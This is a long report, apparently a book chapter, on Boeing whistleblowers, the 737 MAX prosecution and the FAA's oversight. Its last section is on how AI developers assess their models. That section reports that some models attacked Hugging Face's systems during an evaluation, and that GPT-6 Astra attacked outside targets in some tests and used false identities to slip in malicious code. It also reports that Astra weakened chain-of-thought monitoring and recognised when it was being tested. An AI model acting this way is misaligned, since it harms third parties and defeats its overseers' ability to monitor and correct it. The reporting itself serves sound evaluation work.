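Barnett was a quality manager at the factory in North Charleston, South Carolina, where Boeing assembles the 787. According to Newsday, he said he had seen metal shavings near flight-control wiring that could have cut the wires, and problems with up to a quarter of the aircraft's oxygen systems. In 2017 the FAA found that the factory had lost track of at least 53 defective parts. It also required Boeing to clear metal shavings from 787s before delivery. Boeing acknowledged finding some faulty oxygen bottles from a supplier but denied that any had reached an aircraft, so the oxygen allegation is only partly confirmed.

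John Barnett's retaliation case was still undecided when he died. Over two days in March 2024, he testified about what he had seen at the factory between late 2010 and early 2017 (Fortune, 2024). He died on 9 March, the day he was due to continue. The coroner ruled his death a suicide (Cornwell, *Boeing whistleblower John Barnett died by suicide, coroner rules*). Police said he had longstanding mental health challenges, which had intensified "in connection with ongoing legal proceedings".

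His family sued Boeing a year later, alleging that the company's retaliation had driven him to suicide. The two sides settled within about two months, according to FLYING's *Whistleblower’s Wrongful Death Lawsuit Ends in Settlement With Boeing*. The court filing did not include the terms, but Bloomberg's *Boeing to Pay $50,000 Over Suicide of Quality Inspector* (2025) reported a payment of at least $50,000. The settlement ended the lawsuit without a ruling on whether Boeing had retaliated.

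In October 2022, Joshua Dean, a quality auditor at Spirit's factory in Wichita, reported badly drilled holes in the aft pressure bulkhead, the dome that seals the rear of the 737 MAX's cabin. Spirit fired him in April 2023, after he missed a different defect. That August, Boeing and Spirit disclosed badly drilled holes in the same bulkhead, confirming the defect. Dean's more serious claim, that managers had known for months and done nothing, remains in dispute.

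The FAA wrote to Dean in November 2023 that an approved safety programme had dealt with his allegations, but that the agency could not give details because of confidentiality rules. Such rules encourage companies to report their own mistakes, but they also kept Dean from learning which of his claims the agency had confirmed. He died in the spring of 2024, and no known official finding links his death to his complaints.

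### The disputed gaps in the 787

The large sections of a 787 never fit together perfectly, and workers fill the gaps with thin pieces called shims. Boeing's limit for an unfilled gap was five thousandths of an inch, roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper. Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer, said workers had pushed sections together with excessive force instead of filling the gaps. A gap closed this way can measure within the limit, but the joint stays under stress and may crack after years of flying.

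Salehpour's lawyers wrote to the FAA on 19 January 2024 about what he had seen on the 787 in 2021, according to Aviación al Día (2024). They said the problems affected more than 1,000 aircraft. On 17 April he testified to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, alongside Ed Pierson and the former FAA engineer Joe Jacobsen. Salehpour (2024) told the senators that he had worked in aerospace for almost 40 years and was by then on the 777 programme. He said production data showed that workers had not properly dealt with 98.7 percent of the gaps over the limit. He also said that Boeing had moved him off the 787 against his will after he complained.

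Boeing said it had tested the 787's structure far beyond a normal service life, and that maintenance checks on almost 700 aircraft had found no evidence of fatigue. This is good evidence that the fleet was not in immediate danger, but weaker evidence about cracks that might appear late in an aircraft's life, because the oldest 787s had been in service for only about 12 years. The structural test results also apply to other 787s only if workers assembled those aircraft in much the same way as the test airframe.

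Both sides agreed that some 787s had been built with gaps over the limit. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the FAA had halted deliveries in 2021 over similar gaps and later approved Boeing's plans to change its production and inspections. The two sides disagreed about whether those changes had worked and whether the aircraft already in service were safe.

The FAA has investigated Salehpour's concerns, but its conclusions are known only through his lawyer, Debra Katz. Katz said an investigator told her in December 2024 that the report was finished. He could not go into specifics, she said, but she understood from his comments that the agency had substantiated many of Salehpour's concerns. The FAA still had not published the report by June 2025, according to AirlineGeeks' *Lawyer Calls on FAA to Release Report on Boeing 787*.

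In August 2026 the FAA ordered repeated inspections of some 787s because gaps may have exceeded Boeing's limits and high forces could cause cracks. Infobae's *La FAA ordenó inspecciones en aviones Boeing 787 por un defecto* (2026) reported the order alongside Salehpour's claims, and he had described the same mechanism. But the order concerns a joint between the wing and the body, while his best-known claims were about joints between fuselage sections. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026), a Boeing investigation prompted the order, which covers 17 aircraft registered in the United States.

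The dates do not fit well either. *Groundings danger as US FAA orders fatigue checks on 77 Boeing 787*, in Travel Extra, reports that Boeing corrected the process in 2019, before Salehpour joined the programme. Infobae instead reports that the defects originated in 2019. The order makes his account of the danger more credible, because the FAA accepted that this combination of gaps and force can make a 787 unsafe, but it does not establish that the joins he complained about are unsafe.

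### The forward pressure bulkhead

Richard Cuevas, a mechanic employed by Strom Aviation, repaired 787s for Spirit at Boeing's plant in Everett, Washington. Hürriyet Daily News' *Another whistleblower comes forward on Boeing 787 program* reports that in October 2023 he complained to Boeing's ethics office that Spirit had changed the dimensions of fastener holes in the forward pressure bulkhead without Boeing's permission. The bulkhead is in the nose and helps keep the cabin pressurized. Cuevas lost his job in March 2024, and his lawyers then filed complaints with the FAA and OSHA.

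Cuevas thought the problem might affect up to a dozen aircraft. Boeing replied that it had already investigated his claims, dealt with the issues and found no safety concern, according to SupplyChainBrain.

In December 2025 the FAA declared an unsafe condition in the same bulkhead, affecting 135 US aircraft. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) describes excessive gaps and the force used to close them, not the size of the holes, and does not name any whistleblower. The directive is therefore not evidence that Cuevas was right about the holes, though he may have been. It does show that Boeing's reassurance about one alleged defect could not establish that the whole bulkhead was sound.

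The FAA also responded to public comments on its two orders. One person objected that sealant would hide the area of the bulkhead that airlines had to inspect. The FAA replied that the sealant covered only the fasteners and that any crack would extend beyond it. The Foundation for Aviation Safety, which Pierson runs, asked when commenting on the 2026 order what the agency was doing to hold Boeing accountable for recurring defects. The FAA answered only that the question did not request a change to the order.

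### Claims that remain unresolved

Santiago Paredes inspected fuselages at the end of Spirit's production line. He said he had found as many as 200 defects on parts about to go to Boeing, including missing fasteners, and that managers had pressed him to report fewer. Spirit said it strongly disagreed with the allegations in the shareholder lawsuit to which he had contributed. In March 2024, after the door-plug failure, Boeing began requiring its inspectors in Wichita to clear fuselages of significant defects before it would accept them. That supports Paredes's general account, but no inspector can now verify his defect counts on fuselages that left the factory years ago.

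Sam Mohawk, a Boeing inspector at Renton, said the factory had lost track of hundreds of defective parts and that workers might have fitted some of them to new aircraft. He also alleged that Boeing had moved parts out of sight before an FAA inspection in 2023. His claims became public on 18 June 2024, the day Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, testified to the Senate subcommittee. In a memo for that hearing, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) described a safety culture that "insufficiently deters retaliation against employees that speak up". Calhoun acknowledged at the hearing that retaliation happened at Boeing.

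Two other pieces of evidence make Mohawk's account more plausible. The FAA's audit after the door-plug failure found problems with how Boeing handled and stored parts. Merle Meyers, a former quality manager at Everett, also said that employees there had mishandled parts to meet deadlines, and he had hundreds of pages of emails and other documents to support his claim (Chokshi, 2024, *Ex-Everett Boeing manager says workers mishandled parts to meet deadlines*). Neither confirms the most serious allegation, that Boeing deliberately hid parts from the FAA at Renton.

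The retaliation claims are generally harder to check than the claims about aircraft. In April 2024 Boeing's engineering union accused the company of retaliating, through poor performance reviews, against two engineers who had acted for the FAA and insisted on redoing earlier safety work. Boeing said it had investigated and found no retaliation. The union's allegation resembles the retaliation that the expert panel had warned about two months earlier.

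A lawsuit reported in July 2026 alleges that Wisk Aero, a Boeing subsidiary developing an autonomous air taxi, cut FAA-required software testing to meet a deadline. A manager says Wisk fired them for reporting this internally (Popa, 2026, *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit*). Neither claim has been proven.

In August 2026, Boeing told Zonebourse that some of the allegations made against it over the years were unfounded. It said it had dealt with others thoroughly or was still making progress on them under close regulatory supervision (*Boeing : huit ans après les crashs des 737 MAX*).

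### Reports before and after January 2024

The FAA received 11 whistleblower reports about Boeing in all of 2023, or about one a month. According to Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024), it received 126 between 5 January and the end of May 2024, or about 26 a month.

Submissions to Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting channel, also rose. They were more than 500 percent higher in the first two months of 2024 than a year earlier, according to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024). A company official said that those two months had brought in as many submissions as all of 2023. Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) gives an increase of 220 percent for 2024 as a whole. Boeing did not publish the actual numbers, as Mentour Pilot's *Boeing* pointed out about the first report.

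The percentages still allow a rough calculation. For every 100 reports Speak Up received in 2023, or about eight a month, it received 100 in January and February 2024 and 320 over the whole year. That leaves 220 for the last ten months, or 22 a month. Reporting fell by more than half after the initial surge but stayed at over two and a half times the 2023 level.

Boeing called the increase "a sign of progress toward a robust reporting culture". That is possible, since people who expect their employer to listen are more willing to report. But reports also increase when a factory has more defects, or when a well-publicized accident prompts people to report things they noticed years before.

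The timing suggests that publicity and Boeing's encouragement caused most of the initial surge. Quality at Boeing can't have become 26 times worse in January 2024. The higher level later in the year is better evidence of a lasting change in behaviour, although Boeing was still urging employees to use the channel.

Reports to the FAA grew much faster than reports through Boeing's internal channel, though from a very small base. If growing trust in Boeing had been the main cause, one would expect the internal channel's share to rise. Telling the explanations apart would require Boeing to publish how many reports it confirmed, how many employees gave their names and how many later suffered at work. More named reports would suggest trust, and more confirmed reports would suggest either more defects or better reporting of existing ones.

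Boeing has also set up a committee, modelled on those airlines use, to review some of its employees' reports with the FAA and the machinists' union in Washington state. If the committee works as intended, an employee's warning will reach someone outside Boeing's management without the employee having to become a whistleblower.

### What made a report effective

A Boeing employee whose name is not public made the report that led to the quickest action. In 2024 the employee noticed that colleagues in South Carolina seemed to be skipping a required test where the 787's wings join its body and recording it as done. Managers investigated and Boeing told the FAA, which opened its own investigation. The agency said Boeing would have to reinspect every 787 still in production and make a plan for those in service, according to Fortune (2024). Scott Stocker, who ran the 787 programme, publicly thanked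 the employee.

This report concerned a specific test on identifiable aircraft, so anyone with access could check whether it was true. It also reached managers who had the power to act and chose to use it. The employee did not need a lawyer or a journalist. (In November 2026 the FAA ordered inspections of 787s with missing records of production checks, because of concern that lightning could ignite a fuel tank, as Ryan (2026), in *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*, reports. It is not clear whether the two matters are connected.)

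Most of the other confirmed claims were also about something that could be counted or measured. Barnett's lost parts were missing from the factory's inventory, and Dean's holes were the wrong shape. Boeing's ten-second finding about MCAS was also specific, but that was not enough to get it outside the company before the crashes.

Documents helped whistleblowers defend their credibility when the company disputed their accounts, and preserved details that people might forget, but they did not force anyone to act. Salehpour had data and Meyers had hundreds of pages, yet neither has obtained a published finding on his main claims.

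The effect of public attention is harder to judge. The FAA seems to have opened its investigation of Salehpour's claims in March 2024, before the press reported them in April, so publicity probably did not prompt it. Press coverage helped bring him before the Senate, and at the hearings Boeing's chief executive had to answer questions under oath about retaliation. But after more than a year of attention, the FAA had still not published its report. Attention after the door-plug failure may have made Boeing and the FAA quicker to act on other people's warnings, including the one about the skipped tests, though there is no way to check that.

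These are a few well-known cases, and comparing them favours warnings that can be checked quickly, such as one about a hole that an inspector can measure in a day. Schedule pressure and fear among employees can't be checked by examining a single part. To check Pierson's 2018 warning about such problems at the Renton factory, the FAA would have had to interview workers and compare records over several months.

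## 2025–2026: the end of the criminal case and the return of authority to Boeing

Boeing faced a federal criminal charge over MCAS for almost five years. For most of that time, it could not issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. By July 2026, a court had dismissed the charge and the FAA had restored Boeing's authority to issue the certificates. The Justice Department and the FAA acted separately, but each had to decide how far to trust Boeing to correct its own conduct.

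### The charge and the 2021 agreement

On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. According to the department's *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy* (2021), the target of the fraud was the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which evaluates pilot training. Prosecutors alleged that two Boeing employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS.

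This accusation was narrower than the House staff's criticisms. It covered what Boeing had told the officials responsible for pilot training, but not the decision to rely on one sensor or the failure analyses that Boeing never redid.

The Department filed the charge together with a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a charge for a set period and drop it if the company meets the terms. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Jaeger reported in *Compliance Week* that $1.77 billion of this would compensate airlines for the grounding and $500 million would go to the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total.

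The Department did not require an independent monitor to check that Boeing complied. PubKGroup explains that prosecutors blamed specific individuals for the concealment and did not think the misconduct was pervasive.

### The trial of Mark Forkner

Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, was the only person prosecutors put on trial over the MAX. In 2016 he had asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. A jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. His central defence was that he was a scapegoat for a wider failure of Boeing's corporate culture, according to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas.

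The acquittal was awkward for the Department. It had not required Boeing to have a monitor because it blamed particular employees, and the acquitted defendant was the only employee it tried.

The verdict leaves open whether the FAA had accurate information. Prosecutors had to prove that one man meant to deceive the agency, but knowledge of MCAS was scattered across Boeing, so the FAA could have been badly misinformed without anyone telling a provable lie. Even Michael Teal, who approved the more powerful version of MCAS, said he had not known that it relied on one sensor.

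### A rejected plea and a second agreement

The door plug came off the Alaska Airlines flight two days before the agreement's three-year term ended. In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement. The department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* bases this claim on the company's failure to "design, implement, and enforce" a programme to prevent and detect fraud, rather than on the missing bolts.

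Boeing had pleaded not guilty in January 2023, despite its admissions two years earlier. In July 2024 it agreed to plead guilty and serve probation. The Department now insisted on an independent monitor, saying that Boeing could not repair its culture alone. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the Department's choice of monitor.

After Donald Trump took office, the Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea, according to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). On 29 May 2025 it signed a non-prosecution agreement, promising not to pursue the charge unless Boeing broke the new terms.

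| Agreement | Boeing's plea | Main payments | Outside oversight | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021, deferred prosecution | None; it admitted the conduct | $243.6 million penalty, $500 million for families, $1.77 billion for airlines | No monitor | The Department found a breach in May 2024 |
| July 2024, plea agreement | Guilty | A further fine of $243.6 million | A monitor, with a Boeing veto over the choice | The judge rejected it in December 2024 |
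| May 2025, non-prosecution | None | $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for families, $455 million for compliance, safety and quality | A consultant chosen by Boeing | The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 |

The estate of each person killed is entitled to an equal share of the 2025 victims' fund, about $1.28 million. AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* reports that payments were about to start after the appeals failed.

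In ten months, the Justice Department went from insisting on a monitor to accepting Boeing's own consultant. Fortune (2025) reported that the Department cited "significant changes" to Boeing's quality control and anti-fraud programmes since the plea deal. The Department also argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, whereas the agreement guaranteed immediate payments and an end to the case.

### Why the judge dismissed the charge

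O'Connor found neither argument convincing. At a hearing in September 2025, he had asked how a consultant chosen by Boeing would stop a culture of fraud. Government lawyers said the consultant would work "next to Boeing", report to the government and recommend improvements if necessary. O'Connor wrote that the agreement failed "to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public".

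He called the risk of an acquittal "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the offence. He thought Forkner's trial was a poor guide because Forkner had defended himself by blaming the company's culture.

O'Connor was probably right that prosecutors had a strong case. But a trial would have delayed the new payments to families, and the Department said the 2025 fine was already the legal maximum, though the objecting families disputed this. The public's main loss was a conviction, which could have put Boeing on probation under court supervision.

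The judge dismissed the charge anyway, on 6 November 2025. Binding precedent required him to approve the request unless prosecutors had acted in bad faith, for example by taking a bribe, or had failed to give adequate reasons or consult the victims. In a similar case in 1975, an appeals court overruled a trial judge who had refused a dismissal because he disapproved of the bargain behind it.

The families were divided over the deal. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 had "affirmatively supported" it and dozens more had not opposed it, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Dozens of others tried to have the case reopened.

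### The families' appeals

The objecting families' complaints began with the first agreement. In February 2020 the Justice Department told a representative of the Ethiopian crash victims' families that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. It then negotiated the 2021 agreement without consulting the families, and later apologized for what it called an internal miscommunication.

In February 2023 O'Connor ruled that the Department had violated the families' right to confer with prosecutors, through legal error, not bad faith. But he said he had no power to change the agreement. That December the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected the families' challenge as premature. It said the trial court would have to protect their rights at later stages of the case.

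The families returned to the Fifth Circuit after the dismissal and lost again on 31 March 2026. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), three judges held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered, because the agreement had stopped binding anyone when Boeing breached it. They also found that the Justice Department had consulted the families properly in 2025, and that victims' rights law gave the court no jurisdiction to review the dismissal itself.

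Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the families, objected in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the Fifth Circuit had first told the families they were too early and then that they were too late. His complaint has some force, because a court had found that the government broke the law in negotiating the first agreement, yet the families never obtained a remedy.

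In April the families asked the full Fifth Circuit to review the decision, arguing that it would let corporate defendants exploit a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reported on 26 May that the court had refused. No later ruling is known.

The Justice Department can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement. The families argued that too much time had passed, but the Fifth Circuit disagreed because the charge was still pending when Boeing signed. The government therefore has some leverage over Boeing, if prosecutors are willing to use it.

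### What the case established about withholding information

Boeing's admissions show that prosecutors can treat misleading an aviation regulator as a conspiracy against the United States, even when the regulator goes on to approve the product. The case against Boeing never went to trial, however, so although the admissions are strong evidence of what the company did, they are much weaker evidence of how a court would rule if a company fought the charge.

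O'Connor made the most far-reaching ruling in October 2022, when he held that more than a dozen relatives and representatives of the dead were crime victims under federal law because they had shown that Boeing's conspiracy directly harmed them. The ruling connected a deception about pilot training to deaths in two crashes, but it determined who had rights in the case and did not convict Boeing of causing those deaths.

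The appeals court later wrote that pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS had caused the crashes. That is a simplification, since Indonesia's investigators alone had listed nine contributing factors.

The case also did little to address nondisclosure that breaks no rule. The charge depended on an intention to deceive, and the case did not establish that the authorized representatives who knew about the ten-second reaction time had committed a crime by not telling the FAA. The 2020 certification act addresses such nondisclosure more directly, because the FAA can fine a company for knowingly withholding such a finding and does not have to prove a conspiracy.

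The outcome is a mixed deterrent. Boeing's two fines came to $487 million, compared with the nearly $400 million it could have lost under its Southwest contract alone if the FAA had required simulator training. Compensation made the total cost far higher. But a company deciding whether to disclose a problem would also have to consider how likely prosecutors were to discover it and pursue the case to the end. Jonathan Sack, a defence lawyer, concluded in *Boeing DPA Drama Comes To A Close* (2025) that the case showed how powerful prosecutors' discretion is and how little courts can review it.

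### How the FAA gave back the certificates

The FAA had stopped Boeing's ODA unit from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems. It had never revoked the ODA as a whole, so the unit could still make other findings on the agency's behalf.

FAA officials cited improving quality at Boeing when they asked in August 2023 to return the certificates. According to a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, FAA data showed that the average number of issues per inspection was rising. That increase did not support the officials' claim, though it may have reflected more careful inspections rather than worse aircraft.

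The FAA had agreed to set the measurable criteria recommended in the Inspector General's October 2024 audit, with a deadline of 30 September 2025.

Before that deadline, the FAA had to decide whether to renew Boeing's ODA. Ian Won's 2022 renewal letter had listed the changes the agency wanted to see within three years. Boeing was to reduce interference with its representatives, make them more independent, correct problems promptly, audit itself and put its safety management system into practice. Won expected "verification and confirmation" that the changes worked.

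In April 2025, Cantwell asked the FAA whether Boeing had met those conditions and what criteria the agency would apply before giving back any authority. In May, the FAA renewed the ODA for another three years from 1 June, again short of the standard five. A shorter term lets the agency reconsider sooner, but Won had meant the first short renewal to be the period in which Boeing proved itself.

On 26 September 2025 the FAA announced that Boeing could issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft from 29 September, the day before the criteria were due. Boeing and the FAA would issue them in alternate weeks. According to the FAA (2025), the decision followed "a thorough review of Boeing's ongoing production quality". The FAA did not mention any criteria in its announcement.

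Two weeks earlier, the FAA had proposed the $3.1 million fine, partly for interference with safety officials' independence, which was first on Won's list of concerns. The violations were more than a year old, so Boeing could have improved since, but a count of defects on finished aircraft could not show that the interference had stopped.

On 17 July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing would issue the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July. The Spokesman-Review's *FAA returning ticketing authority to Boeing for 737 MAX, 787 planes* reported that the agency had told Congress in an email that the decision reflected "consistent production quality" and its confidence in Boeing.

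### The evidence of comparable findings

The FAA's main evidence was that, over eight months, it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and its own (FAA (2026)). It did not say how many aircraft were inspected or how many defects were found. It also did not explain how similar the results had to be to count as comparable, or why it used eight months of an arrangement that had lasted almost ten. The FAA may have set the criteria the Inspector General wanted without publishing them. Without those criteria, outsiders can't tell whether Boeing met a standard set in advance or the agency decided afterwards that the results were good enough.

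It is not entirely clear who made the findings. The Associated Press (2026) understood the FAA to mean that Boeing and government inspectors had reported similar findings when they issued certificates. The agency's wording could also cover defects that its own inspectors found elsewhere in the factory during the weeks when Boeing issued certificates. That would be a stronger check on Boeing, because the same inspectors would be judging both the aircraft Boeing certified and those the FAA certified.

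Alternating weeks was a sensible way to compare the FAA with Boeing's unit, because both would see the effects if a supplier sent worse parts or the factory hired many new workers. If Boeing's unit had been much more lenient than the FAA, it should have reported noticeably fewer findings in its weeks. Similar results are therefore some evidence that Boeing's representatives were not approving aircraft too easily.

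How much evidence depends on the numbers. At 38 aircraft a month, Boeing would build about 300 MAXs in eight months, or 150 for each side. Suppose that FAA inspectors found a serious defect in one aircraft in ten, which would be 15 in total. If Boeing's unit missed a third of such defects, it would find about 10. A difference of five could easily be chance, so the two sides might look comparable even though one was missing many more defects. (These are invented rates, because the FAA has not published the real ones.)

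The comparison is weaker still as a test for hidden defects. Each side normally inspected different aircraft, but at the same late stage of production. If wall panels cover empty bolt holes, neither an FAA inspector nor a Boeing representative will find the defect, and their results will agree. The FAA had certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft with four bolts missing, so matching its performance at that stage is a low standard.

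To find out how many defects both Boeing's representatives and its own inspectors missed, the FAA could open up a random sample of finished aircraft, or count the production defects that airlines later found. It could also have the two groups examine the same aircraft separately. If each group found many defects that the other had overlooked, there would probably be others that both had missed.

Boeing's representatives also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors and that the company wanted its full authority back, so they had good reason to be careful. Since 20 July 2026 there have been no FAA weeks to compare with Boeing's, so a gradual decline in Boeing's standards would be harder to notice.

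### Moving inspectors into the factory

The better argument for letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again is that it frees the FAA's inspectors for more useful work. The agency said in 2025 that more of them would watch critical stages of assembly, look for trends and check that mechanics followed the approved design. They would also observe whether Boeing's employees could report safety problems without fear.

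This is the right place to look for something like a missing bolt. It also makes the comparable findings less important, because if a final inspection can catch few hidden defects no matter who performs it, the FAA loses little by letting Boeing do it.

However, when Boeing issues the certificates, the FAA loses a chance to refuse an individual aircraft before delivery. In proposing its fine, the agency said Boeing had presented two unairworthy aircraft for approval. The benefit also depends on inspectors spending the saved time in the factory and knowing what to look for. The FAA did not say how many hours it expected to free. In 2024 the Inspector General had found that the agency did not use data to decide where to send its auditors.

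### Faster production and unresolved design questions

The FAA relaxed its other main restriction over the same period. It had limited Boeing to 38 MAXs a month after the door-plug failure, and it raised the limit in steps to 47 by the summer of 2026, the Associated Press reported. The higher limit allows 108 more aircraft a year but is still below the 52 a month that Boeing was building before April 2019.

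Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had told a hearing in April 2025 that the company would not increase production unless its performance showed "a stable production system" (Fortune, 2025). Raising the limit gradually let the FAA see how the factory coped with each increase. But a higher rate also gives inspectors more aircraft to watch, and the Renton factory was under schedule pressure when Ed Pierson wrote his warning in 2018.

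These changes did not resolve how the FAA handles disputes about a design. In April 2026 the Inspector General reported on an internal FAA disagreement over engine smoke. Two months later the FAA proposed to speed up certification. A faster process could free engineers from routine work, but it could also leave them less time to discover what a manufacturer has not told them. Comparing finished aircraft with their approved design does not help in judging that risk, because the design itself can have a fault, as it did with MCAS.

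## How AI developers assess their own models in 2026

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI developers, decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release. The FAA has to approve an airliner before it carries passengers, but no agency in the United States or the European Union has to approve an AI model before the public uses it. Developers use procedures they wrote themselves, and a few recent laws require them to publish and follow those procedures.

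### From the safety framework to the system card

The developer starts with a safety framework, which lists the dangers to watch for, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. For each danger it sets a threshold, a description of the abilities that would make a model count as dangerous. Staff test each new model and judge whether it has crossed a threshold. If it has, they add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or limiting who may use it. Senior managers decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release, and the company publishes a system card, a report on its tests and judgements.

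OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels of danger. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development. Staff write one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads both, estimates the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The leadership can reject the advice. The April 2025 version of the framework does not name the group's members, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

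OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees these decisions. Peters reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* (2024) that the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns. Committee member Paul Christiano has worked on AI standards for the US government, according to the OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI restructured, two state attorneys general obtained a condition that its directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). However, the committee relies on the company's leadership to brief it on the tests.

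OpenAI may have reorganized the staff who run this process while they were assessing its newest model. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary that the organization does not endorse, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and gave the work to other groups.

### The "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra

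GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical, and the rating is for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

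OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule this out, and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after that incident and held back certain larger training runs for longer. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

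OpenAI's own staff produced most of the evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the model may have met some of these flaws in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one and used that. Staff therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did well on it, and during the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

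In the most direct test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to break in, without offering any ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. It also broke the security of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

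Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. One browser and one operating system are also probably too few to count as "many" critical systems.

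OpenAI could have used either point to argue that Astra fell below the threshold. It chose the stricter rating, which brought delays and restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity. A reputation for dangerous skill can attract customers, but on balance the rating went against OpenAI's commercial interest, which makes it more credible.

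### Whether the safeguards were good enough

The second judgement, that the safeguards were sufficient, allowed OpenAI to release the model. The system card contains only a summary of the internal report behind that judgement, because some details could help attackers. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders cannot check the most commercially important decision in the process.

In the published results, Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of cyber requests designed to trick it into helping, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private companies also tried to bypass the safeguards, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

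OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not attack anyone on its own initiative, as other OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face. Staff gave each model extremely difficult hacking tasks and placed nearby a vulnerable system it had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into that system in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, designed its own test of the same tendency and got a different result. In a simulated hacking exercise, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it more explicitly. In some runs, Astra invented false identities and made honest contributions to a software project so that the developers would later accept its malicious code.

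Astra often treated the exercise as a possible simulation, so it might behave better with real targets. But the Institute pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly described their surroundings as simulated before attacking real systems. Anyone who had seen only OpenAI's test might have thought the problem was solved.

Another safeguard is an automated monitor that reads Astra's chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers, and can stop a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, partly because its notes contain less incriminating information. The Institute found that Astra could follow instructions about its own notes in 93 percent of samples, up from 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra anyway, reasoning that the model was less likely to break safety restrictions.

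That reasoning depends on behavioural tests, which Astra can increasingly recognize. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra wrote in its notes about being tested in 41 percent of samples at one setting and 51 percent at the highest. Apollo saw little misbehaviour but did not consider this substantial evidence either way, because of Astra's awareness of being tested and the short testing period.

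### Showing that a danger is absent

It is easier to prove that a model has crossed a threshold than that it has not. A working attack on a browser proves that it has, but a failed attempt might mean that the model lacks the ability or held back, or that the testers used it badly.

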